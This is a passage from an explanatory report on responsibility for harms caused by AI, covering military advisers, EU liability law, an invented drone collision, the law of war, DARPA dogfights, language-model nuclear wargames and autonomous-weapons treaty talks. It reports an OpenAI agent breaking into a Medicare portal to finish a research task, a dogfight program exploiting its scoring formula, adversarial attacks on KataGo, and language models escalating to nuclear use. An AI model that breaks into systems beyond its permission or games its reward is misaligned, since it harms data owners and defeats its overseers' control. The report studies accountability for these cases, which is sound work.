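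3. She therefore has nothing to go on except how reliable the adviser is in general.
4. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who tested the system and approved it for use.
5. So if she uses the system as directed and the plan fails, responsibility rests mainly with those who authorised and regulate it.

If she refuses, she can defend her decision by ordinary military standards but may lose a decisive advantage. If she accepts, some of her soldiers will probably face more danger than under a conventional plan, and others less. Even afterwards, nobody can be sure she chose well, because nobody can observe what the other plan would have achieved.

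Simpson argues that the same conclusion holds even when the advice isn't surprising. Once a military has approved a system, commanders who follow its advice deserve neither blame nor praise. He expects this to end a long tradition of celebrating great commanders.

This is a forecast. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, which contains the chapter, was written in the first half of 2023, according to its preface. Simpson's closest military evidence is a series of simulated dogfights that an AI won 5–0 against a human pilot. The AI favoured head-on gunshots, which human pilots avoid because they risk a collision. But Simpson doubts how far a simulation predicts real combat, and flying one aircraft is a much narrower task than planning a campaign.

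### Responsible without being blameworthy

Simpson holds that some person or organisation is always responsible for a death that an autonomous weapon causes, so he rejects step 4 of the argument for a gap. But he distinguishes being *responsible*, which means that the outcome is yours to answer for, from being *blameworthy*, which also requires that you acted wrongly. On this view, someone can be responsible for a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it.

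Suppose that human crews working alone mistakenly kill a civilian in ten of every thousand attacks. Careful tests show that a new system would reduce this to six, and the defence ministry approves it. One of its attacks then kills a farmer by mistake. The ministry is responsible and owes his family an answer. Whether it is also blameworthy depends on how it reached its decision. It would be blameworthy if it had hidden a known fault. Under conditions that Simpson adopts from earlier work, it would also be blameworthy if a feasible design could have reduced the figure to four, or if the system protected the ministry's own soldiers by shifting danger onto civilians. If none of this were true and the expected military benefit justified the remaining risk, the farmer's death would be a tragedy for which no one was to blame.

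In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) similarly argue that there is no responsibility gap, because harms from autonomous machines are either blameless or the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the real issue is whether the machines' level of risk is morally acceptable.

This is a strong answer to the demand for someone to blame, but it only partly answers Sparrow. The ministry can explain why it approved the system, but it may be unable to explain why the system attacked this farmer. If respect for the dead requires an explanation of the attack itself, showing that the system was approved carefully does not meet that requirement.

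### The objection from medicine

Simpson considers an objection from medical ethics. An AI that diagnoses more accurately than doctors may still damage patients' trust in their doctors, or leave patients with less say in their treatment. Many writers think this could justify limits on such systems even if patients' health suffered. Similar reasoning might then justify limits on an AI that advises a commander.

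He accepts the point for medicine, because a patient may choose to run a higher risk in order to know the reasons for a treatment. But soldiers in a professional army agree when they join to obey orders and face danger, and nobody asks for their consent again before each operation. Their commander has a duty to expose them to no more risk than the campaign requires, so she may not accept worse results in order to have a plan she can explain. If the military knows that the AI's plan is better, she has a duty to follow it.

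This answer has two weaknesses. Simpson's argument from consent doesn't apply to civilians near the fighting, who never consented, although he does require commanders to minimise the risk to them. Conscripts didn't consent in any meaningful sense either. He also treats explanation as a "softer" value that competes with good results, but an explanation can improve results by revealing a mistake, such as an outdated map.

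In medical ethics, *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* accepts that the duty to defer to a system grows the more it outperforms people, but argues that its designers and users still share responsibility.

### The operator as a moral crumple zone

Simpson's most extreme example is a future version of Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles. In his scenario, swarms of drones attack at close range, and the gun must engage 1,000 targets in five seconds. It fires only while an operator holds down a button.

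She is in the loop, but the gun spends only five milliseconds on each target. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react, so if she saw a friendly helicopter among the drones, the gun would engage about 50 more targets before she could let go. Simpson doubts that she is responsible for any mistaken shot in a way that would justify holding her liable. He adds that the arrangement could suit the military by letting it shift the blame to her, and that this would exploit her.

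The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system and protect the organisation and the technology. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* describes the same pattern in care work, where the nearest human takes the blame when a system fails.

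Trying to prevent a responsibility gap, where nobody is responsible, can produce a crumple zone, where somebody takes the blame for what they could not control. Sparrow saw this danger in the proposal to make the commanding officer answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which he thought would be unfair to the officer. A law that requires a human to approve each action could have the same effect if it doesn't also require that the person have the time and information to judge it.

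Blame does not always fall on the person closest to a failure. Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns and the Überlingen collision also faulted the organisations behind the operators. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research by Noh in which laypeople spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI. The risk of blaming the nearest person is probably greatest when an organisation investigates itself.

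### Whether a commander who can refuse is absolved

Simpson argues that surprising advice erodes responsibility just as speed does, but the comparison is weak when there is time to take precautions. The operator with the button has no time to think, whereas a commander in a headquarters may have hours. She can ask for a second analysis, keep forces in reserve or try the plan on a small scale first.

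She may also have better information than the adviser's overall record. Here is an invented record of 1,000 recommendations:

| Type of advice | Recommendations | Sound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the staff would expect | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Surprising | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95% |

A commander deciding whether to trust a surprising plan should consider that 60% of the adviser's surprising plans are sound, rather than rely on its being "95% reliable". Whether 60% is good enough depends on the stakes. If a sound plan gains as much as a bad one loses, following 100 surprising recommendations brings a net benefit (60 − 40 = 20). If a bad plan does twice as much damage as a sound one does good, following them brings a net loss (60 − 2 × 40 = −20). Judging how much her force can stand to lose is part of a commander's job, and a test report cannot replace that judgment.

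Testers would find the 60% hard to measure, because they would need many surprising recommendations and some way to tell which were sound. That is possible in a simulation but rarely in war. If they haven't measured it, she should at least know that.

Simpson's supposed duty to follow the AI has a related difficulty. It applies when the military knows that the recommended plan is better, yet he also says that nobody can know this in advance about a particular surprising plan. The duty can therefore rest only on the AI's average performance, and a commander with specific evidence against the plan, such as a new report of enemy soldiers in the town, may have good reason to refuse.

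A plan can look wrong to a commander because it breaks with normal tactics or because it would kill many civilians. Simpson's argument concerns tactics, where the AI's judgement may be better than the commander's. It gives the commander no reason to distrust her own judgement that an attack would be a crime. If she followed advice to shell a hospital, she could not defend herself by citing the adviser's success rate.

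Simpson is therefore right that a commander may deserve no blame when a plan she approved fails for reasons she could not have discovered. She remains responsible for using the system in suitable conditions, for how much she risks on its advice and for refusing plans that she can see are wrong. DKI APCSS similarly maintains that an audit trail provides the evidence needed to hold a commander to account and does not absolve her.

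### What an authorising body can foresee

Unlike the commander, the people who approve a system can run it thousands of times, hire experts to attack it and take months to decide. But they know less than she does about the battle in which she will use it. Simpson points out that training differs from real operations because the enemy adapts, and this limits the testers as much as the commander. The attacks on KataGo succeeded again after each repair, so a good test result may stop being reliable once an enemy starts looking for weaknesses.

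The authorising body also cannot foresee the particular recommendation that leads to disaster. Under premise 1 it would be no more responsible than the commander, and the gap would remain. Simpson's transfer of responsibility works only if people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the act. But that standard also applies to the commander whenever she knows of a risk and can reduce it. The authorising body deserves the larger share of responsibility because it knows more about the system's general reliability and can withhold approval.

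An authorising body is also usually a group, and groups can have responsibility gaps of their own. In this invented example, three officials must approve an adviser if it is both reliable and safe for civilians:

| Official | Reliable? | Safe for civilians? | Would approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officials vote on each criterion separately, the adviser passes both votes and goes into service, although two of the three think it should not. If it then kills civilians, B can say she voted that it was unsafe, C can say he thought it unfit for use, and A can say one vote alone could not have approved it.

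*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Braham and van Hees about such decisions. A procedure that leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility among the members must be a "dictatorship", in which one person determines the outcome. An organisation can come close to this by requiring one named official to approve each system. That gives the public somebody to question, but the official would be another moral crumple zone if she signed off, under pressure not to delay, on tests she could not check. To avoid this, she needs access to the test results, independent advice about what they leave out, and the authority to refuse approval.

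## How the law assigns liability when a decision cannot be explained

A court can order a company to pay for harm without deciding that anyone deserves blame for it. The law can therefore avoid much of the dispute about responsibility gaps, but the injured person still has to prove her case. In an ordinary negligence claim, she must show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. In a claim over a faulty product, she usually doesn't have to show carelessness, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

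Opacity can hide why an AI system caused harm. Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a cyclist. Its training may have been flawed, a sensor may have failed, or the swerve may have been the least bad option. The cyclist can't tell which, and even the manufacturer, which has the training data and logs, may struggle to. Mondaq's *Defective by design* notes that manufacturers know more about their products than claimants do, and that this has long blocked claims, especially those over sophisticated technology.

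### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects it, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. An emergent strategy could therefore make a product defective even if nobody can identify a faulty line of code.

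The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but she gets some help. Once she has made her claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. A court can also order the company to present this evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is a network with millions of weights. The court must presume a defect if:

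- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Another presumption is meant for cases like the cyclist's. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

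The directive does not define "likely", so this help may matter more in some countries than in others. A German civil court normally has to be convinced that a claim is true, so a lower standard makes a real difference there. An Irish court already requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, which may be nearly the same standard as "likely".

A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, which is harder than proving that nobody had. The maker of a commercial product with a hidden weakness like KataGo's would struggle to prove this, because researchers found KataGo's weakness once they looked for it. Member states may remove this defence, within limits.

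Companies can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect is in software the manufacturer still controls, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A manufacturer that can still update a drone therefore can't avoid liability just because the drone learned to behave dangerously after it was sold.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the directive's original scope as products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed this to after 8 December. This closed a one-day gap, because the old rules apply only to products from before 9 December and neither law would have covered a product first sold on that date. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a state is late, its claimants will mostly have to rely on the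 old national rules, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims that depend on fault.

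### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is meant to prevent harm, whereas liability law applies after someone has suffered it. Providers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, and they must be aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

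The duty is closer to the tracing condition for meaningful human control than to requiring a human to approve every action, because nobody has to explain each decision. It gives little help to a supervisor who has only seconds to act.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

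The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. In civil aviation, its oversight duty applies indirectly, because the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under its aviation safety law. Manufacturers will have to meet those requirements in whatever form the rules adopt them. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has already proposed some of these rules. If a manufacturer breaks such a rule once it is binding, a court may have to presume that the product was defective, which could help an injured person's claim.

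### An invented collision between two delivery drones

In this example, two firms, Alder and Birch, deliver parcels over the same town in 2028. Alder buys its drones from a manufacturer called Heron, while Birch builds and trains its own. Each fleet learned to avoid collisions by training in simulations that contained only its own type of drone. Heron's drones learned to turn right when passing each other, and Birch's learned to turn left.

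A Heron drone flying north meets a Birch drone flying south. The Heron turns right and the Birch turns left, so both head east and collide. Falling debris breaks a pedestrian's arm and wrecks her bicycle.

| Defendant | What the pedestrian would try to show | Records she would need |
|---|---|---|
| Alder or Birch, as operator | That it flew the drone and, where the law requires fault, that it ignored the risk of meeting other fleets | Flight logs, software versions, alerts, and what the human supervisor saw and did |
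| Heron or Birch, as manufacturer | That the drone was defective because it could not cope with another fleet | Sensor data, the exact version of the network, training settings, and results of tests with other drones |
| The traffic-service provider | That it approved conflicting flights or failed to pass on a position in time | Flight authorisations and time-stamped position messages |

The pedestrian's claim against the operators depends on national law. In Germany, the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, is liable to people on the ground without proof of fault, so she would not have to explain either drone's decision. In a country that requires proof of fault, she could argue that a careful operator would have asked whether anyone had tested its drones with other fleets.

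She can base her claim against the manufacturers on the EU directive. Birch counts as a manufacturer because it develops drones for its own use. She could argue that a mid-air collision in clear weather is an obvious malfunction. Heron would reply that its drone did what it had learned to do and never hits another Heron drone, and Birch could say the same about its own. If the court accepts this, she can still rely on technical complexity and try to show that a defect is likely. The best defect to argue is the drones' inability to deal with unfamiliar drones, since neither turning right nor turning left is wrong in itself. The court would also have to decide whether rival drones in the same airspace count as products that people use "together".

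If the court finds both manufacturers liable and awards the pedestrian €40,000, she can collect the full amount from either one, so Heron would have to pay it all if Birch went bankrupt. If only Heron were liable, it would still owe the full amount even if someone else contributed to the accident, unless the pedestrian herself was at fault.

She does not need to know why either network steered to the side it did. With the recorded sensor data and the right version of each network, an expert could replay the encounter in a simulator, then run it again with a second Heron drone in place of the Birch drone. If the two Heron drones pass each other safely, that is strong evidence that the clash of conventions caused the collision.

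The traffic-service provider may be harder to sue. In U-space, the EU's system for managing drone traffic, certified providers authorise flights and send operators information about nearby aircraft. If the drone needs such a service to function and its manufacturer agreed to the connection, the service may count as part of the product under the directive. Otherwise the pedestrian would usually have to prove negligence and that a correct message would have arrived in time to prevent the harm.

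Alder would have a weaker case than the pedestrian if it sought compensation for its drone. The directive compensates only natural persons, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Alder would need a contract with Heron that covers the loss, or proof that Birch was at fault.

Any of these claims could fail if the records were deleted. The European Union's directive requires companies to disclose the evidence they have, but imposes no general duty to create or keep records. If Birch retrained its network every week and deleted the old versions, no one could replay the encounter. The pedestrian might still win through a presumption, but Alder probably could not. For accidents like this one, a duty to save the sensor data and the network version would be more useful than a requirement to explain the network's decisions.

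### Responsibility in war

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must, where appropriate, pay compensation for violations. A state bound by the protocol could not escape responsibility by saying that a machine chose the target, because its own forces deployed the machine. But killing someone by mistake is not always a violation. If the forces took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed that the target was military, the attack may have been lawful. Victims also have few ways to enforce a claim. In 2012, the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune in Italian courts even for war crimes its forces committed in the Second World War.

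The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them and failed to take all reasonable measures within her power. The rule applies readily to a commander who ignores reports that her soldiers are using a weapon against civilians. It is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, because it requires a crime by someone under her command, and a machine cannot commit a crime. If no soldier has committed one either, a prosecutor has to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal.

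That usually requires intent. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the Rome Statute requires that a person intentionally directed the attack against them. Under its general rule, someone also intends a consequence if she knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The weapon that picks a wrong target once in 200 attacks has a 39% chance of making an error over 100 attacks, which is far too low for a commander to know that one will happen. Over 1,000 attacks, the chance rises to 99.3%, and the commander can be nearly certain that the weapon will hit a wrong target at least once. Even then, it is unsettled whether knowing an error rate would amount to intending an attack on civilians.

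The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard. It held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, which would make it easier to convict a commander who knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Prosecutors might also consider charging the people who built the weapon. "Scapegoats!", a chapter by Afonso Seixas Nunes in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, covers the liability of programmers and designers. Programmers may be even harder to convict than commanders, since they may have finished their work years before the attack and know nothing about it. Some governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because it is difficult to convict anyone.

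### OpenAI before an Australian parliamentary inquiry

Intent is also a problem in peacetime. During internal training and evaluation in June 2026, an OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

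Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened:

- *19 June, Australian time.* The agent broke into the portal.
- *12 August.* By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident in a review of past runs.
- *10 September.* OpenAI emailed a government address for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- *11 September.* Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
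- *15 September.* They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

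Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, and said it would have been better to pass on partial information. These answers were about people's decisions, so OpenAI could give them without explaining why the agent had broken in instead of reporting that the data was unavailable.

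The legal consequences have been slight so far. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had not opened a criminal investigation and had received no formal report of a crime. On 10 November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review it ordered after the breach. It plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory security and safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly.

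The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if an AI model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions without proving that anyone intended a break-in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

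None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the recommendations only call for officials to consider reporting requirements and set no starting date. The government expects to introduce its AI standards to parliament in 2027.

The United States has a similar gap in its criminal law, and California has partly closed one in civil law. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article, notes that the federal offence of breaking into a computer requires a person to act intentionally or knowingly. A company can deny that it did so when its agent acted unexpectedly. In civil cases, California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, but after the break-ins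 at Hugging Face and Medicare, a developer would find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking into someone else's computers to complete a task.

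## Arguments for and against urgent limits in defence

The UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and a majority of governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons before the weapons spread, rather than leaving courts to deal with the harm afterwards. The United States, Russia and several other military powers oppose such rules. Both sides have little evidence to draw on, because armed forces publish little about their learning systems.

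### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for programs that could fly a simulated F-16 fighter in close combat. A program from Heron Systems, a company with 30 employees according to The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020), won the contest. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", in five dogfights in a row (DARPA, 2020).

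This is the contest that Simpson cited, in which the program favoured head-on gunshots. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* similarly reports accurate hits "often in the first merge", the moment opposing aircraft first meet. According to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, US Air Force rules forbid human pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angle from which they may fire. The program flew within the limits of a real F-16 but did not have to follow those rules. Banger followed them at first, then tried to learn from the program's methods. He survived longer in each round but never hit his opponent.

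The scoring rules help to explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe them from the side of the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, whose program also beat a human pilot 5–0. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

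(3000 − d) / 2500

This comes to 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 1 at 500 feet. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other, closing at 1,760 feet a second (1,200 miles an hour), and one of them holds its aim. It crosses the scoring zone in 1.4 seconds and does about 0.7 units of damage. Chasing its opponent at a steady 2,500 feet, it would need about 3.6 seconds to do the same. The formula has no term for the risk of a collision, so it rewarded a program with excellent aim for attacking head-on. Heron may also have used extra rewards in training, as Lockheed Martin did, so the formula may not fully explain the tactic.

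The contest was also easier for the programs than combat would be. The simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, and Aviation Today (2020) quotes a weapons-school graduate who pointed out that no pilot has such perfect information in a real fight.

DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first in-air dogfights between an AI-controlled F-16 and a human-piloted one. The AI had taught itself in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. Engineers changed the software overnight between flights, altering more than 100,000 lines in total, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

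This time the AI never broke human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video described by Breaking Defense (2024), but engineers had worked hard to write safety limits into the software. Safety pilots on board could also switch the AI off, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. They would not always have had time. The magazine *Flying* reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision, so the programmed limits probably protected the crews better than the switch did. DARPA has classified the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI still had an advantage under those limits.

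Even less is public about weapons in the field. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* stated that forces were deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. That same month, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use on the battlefield, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. By November, activists were describing a few cases of armed drones striking on their own but no widespread use, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. These accounts differ partly because someone who watches a drone hit a truck can't see whether a person approved the strike. None of the accounts describes a weapon devising its own tactics in combat.

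### Language models in simulated crises

A bad decision in a crisis between nuclear powers could endanger millions of people, far more than a head-on attack between two aircraft. Researchers have tested how language models behave in such crises by having them play the countries' leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations where eight copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The possible actions ranged from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models tended to escalate, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and sudden escalations were hard to predict. The most erratic model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, once justified a nuclear strike by writing "We have it! Let's use it", though nuclear strikes were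 rare.

Those models are several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London repeated the exercise with newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model surrendered or gave in completely.

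The 95% is a share of games, each of which gave the models many chances to escalate, so it is weak evidence about any single decision. With only 21 games, the long-run share could also be as low as about 76%, even if the scenario stayed the same. Behaviour also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a known final turn. A defence ministry that had tested it only in open-ended games would have greatly overestimated its safety.

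The main objection is that models' behaviour in a game may not predict their behaviour in real use. Their choices had no real consequences, and they may have recognised a familiar genre, since their training text contains plenty of fiction and strategic theory about nuclear war. In Bin Tareaf's experiments with the naming game, a change in wording alone could alter what a group of agents did. Payne also did not have people play the same games, so the rules may account for part of the escalation.

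Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with people in another game, described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had the models simulate the same teams. The two groups' responses matched on many points, but the models' could be more aggressive and changed a lot when the scenario changed. These results are a reason for caution about using a model as an adviser in a crisis. They do not show how often such an adviser would recommend something disastrous, because governments would presumably give it different instructions, and they could also ignore its advice.

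### A ban on some weapons and restrictions on others

The name of the campaign Stop Killer Robots suggests a single ban on everything. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, asks for less. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. It proposes two bans, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. These invented examples illustrate the difference:

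| Proposal | A weapon it would forbid | A weapon it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | A drone that roams a region and attacks whatever it has learned to treat as hostile | An interceptor that reaches an incoming missile by an unexpected path |
| Ban on targeting people | A gun that reliably fires at anyone who enters a zone | A weapon that recognises and attacks tanks |
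| Restrictions on the rest | An anti-tank drone that may hunt anywhere until its battery runs out | The same drone over an empty valley for one hour, with a way to switch it off |

Governments have been negotiating similar wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In December 2025 the expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". This wording would allow an emergent strategy as long as people could anticipate and limit its effects. A weapon could fly in a way its users did not expect, but it would break the rule if it attacked something they did not expect.

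The second ban has little to do with emergent strategies, since it would also cover a gun with a simple motion sensor. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Sparrow raised the same worry with the example of an aircraft that bombs soldiers who want to surrender. The ICRC also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. Better software would help protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, but it could worsen the weapons' spread to these other groups.

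For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, so the weapon has less to assess.

The December draft also asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This line bears more directly on emergent strategies than any other in the draft. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after what Austria called last-minute changes by a few delegations. At a meeting the following week, France listed limits on such changes among the missing elements, according to the UN's automatic transcript,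 *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States said that the group needed more time to settle when and how to review modified systems. Governments thus found it easier to agree on general principles than on how far a weapon may alter itself.

### The case for acting now

Supporters of urgent limits first point to unpredictability. The ICRC writes that adding AI "exponentially increases" unpredictability, particularly when the AI can respond differently to the same input. It gives no measurement for "exponentially", but KataGo's hidden weakness supports the worry. Stop Killer Robots argues that nobody could reliably test more complex weapons in the way that simpler ones require. This is a strong argument against deploying a learned targeting system based on test scores alone. It is weaker against a weapon with tight limits on where, when and at what it may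 fire, because those limits still hold if the learned part fails.

A second concern is escalation at machine speed. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the think tank CNAS, has warned of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on two sides react to each other faster than commanders can follow. In the Flash Crash of 2010, the futures exchange could pause trading for everyone in its market, but no outside body can pause both sides of a war. This makes the danger more worrying in defence than in finance, although no known conflict has started this way. Limiting how many targets a weapon may engage before a person must renew its permission would partly slow such escalation, and the December draft included a limit on the number of engagements.

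The third argument concerns accountability. On 25 August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint appeal that responsibility for errors could become "harder to establish". Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Opponents can answer that a state is responsible for its forces whatever weapons they use, and that under the draft itself nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This is legally correct, but it would still be difficult to convict a commander who merely knew a weapon's error rate, and the draft left investigations to the states whose weapons had caused the harm.

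The last argument is that limits are easier to agree on before a weapon is widely used. Once armies depend on it, they have more to lose by giving it up, and manufacturers and trained units have an interest in keeping it. The ICRC points to the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995, before such weapons had spread. The precedent is encouraging, but blinding lasers were an easier case because they had limited military value, and an inspector can tell what a laser is for more easily than what a drone's software will do.

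The ICRC also counts the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as successes, and both came after decades of use. States can therefore agree on limits late, but by then these weapons had killed and maimed a great many civilians, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Delay may also do less harm than campaigners suggest if early rules would be vague. Governments could agree now on the limits they understand, such as those on targets and duration, and add requirements for testing learned systems later.

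### The case against new limits

Russia and the United States both maintain that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons. At the September meeting, Russia saw no convincing arguments for more restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how to exercise human control. The United States wanted to spell out how existing rules apply and what states should do to comply. The American position is stronger because existing law prohibits indiscriminate attacks regardless of who or what selects the target.

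It does not specify how well an army must test a learned targeting system or how often it must repeat the tests after retraining. Two countries could set very different standards and both claim to comply. Austria warned at the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Some of the disagreement is also smaller than it looks. If a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects only restates existing law, a country that already complies gives up nothing by accepting it. Another United Nations transcript records that Türkiye agreed to the September text on that understanding, while opposing any step towards a binding treaty. The ICRC's ban on targeting people and its restriction to targets that are military by nature do go beyond existing law, so anyone who claims that existing law is enough has to argue against these two limits.

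Another objection is that limits would bind only the countries that keep them. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that advised Congress, opposed a global ban in 2021 partly because it expected promises from Russia or China to be empty. Compliance is also hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update may be all it takes to turn a drone that waits for human approval into one that doesn't. Countries can also leave a treaty when the threat to them grows. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left the treaty against landmines in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia.

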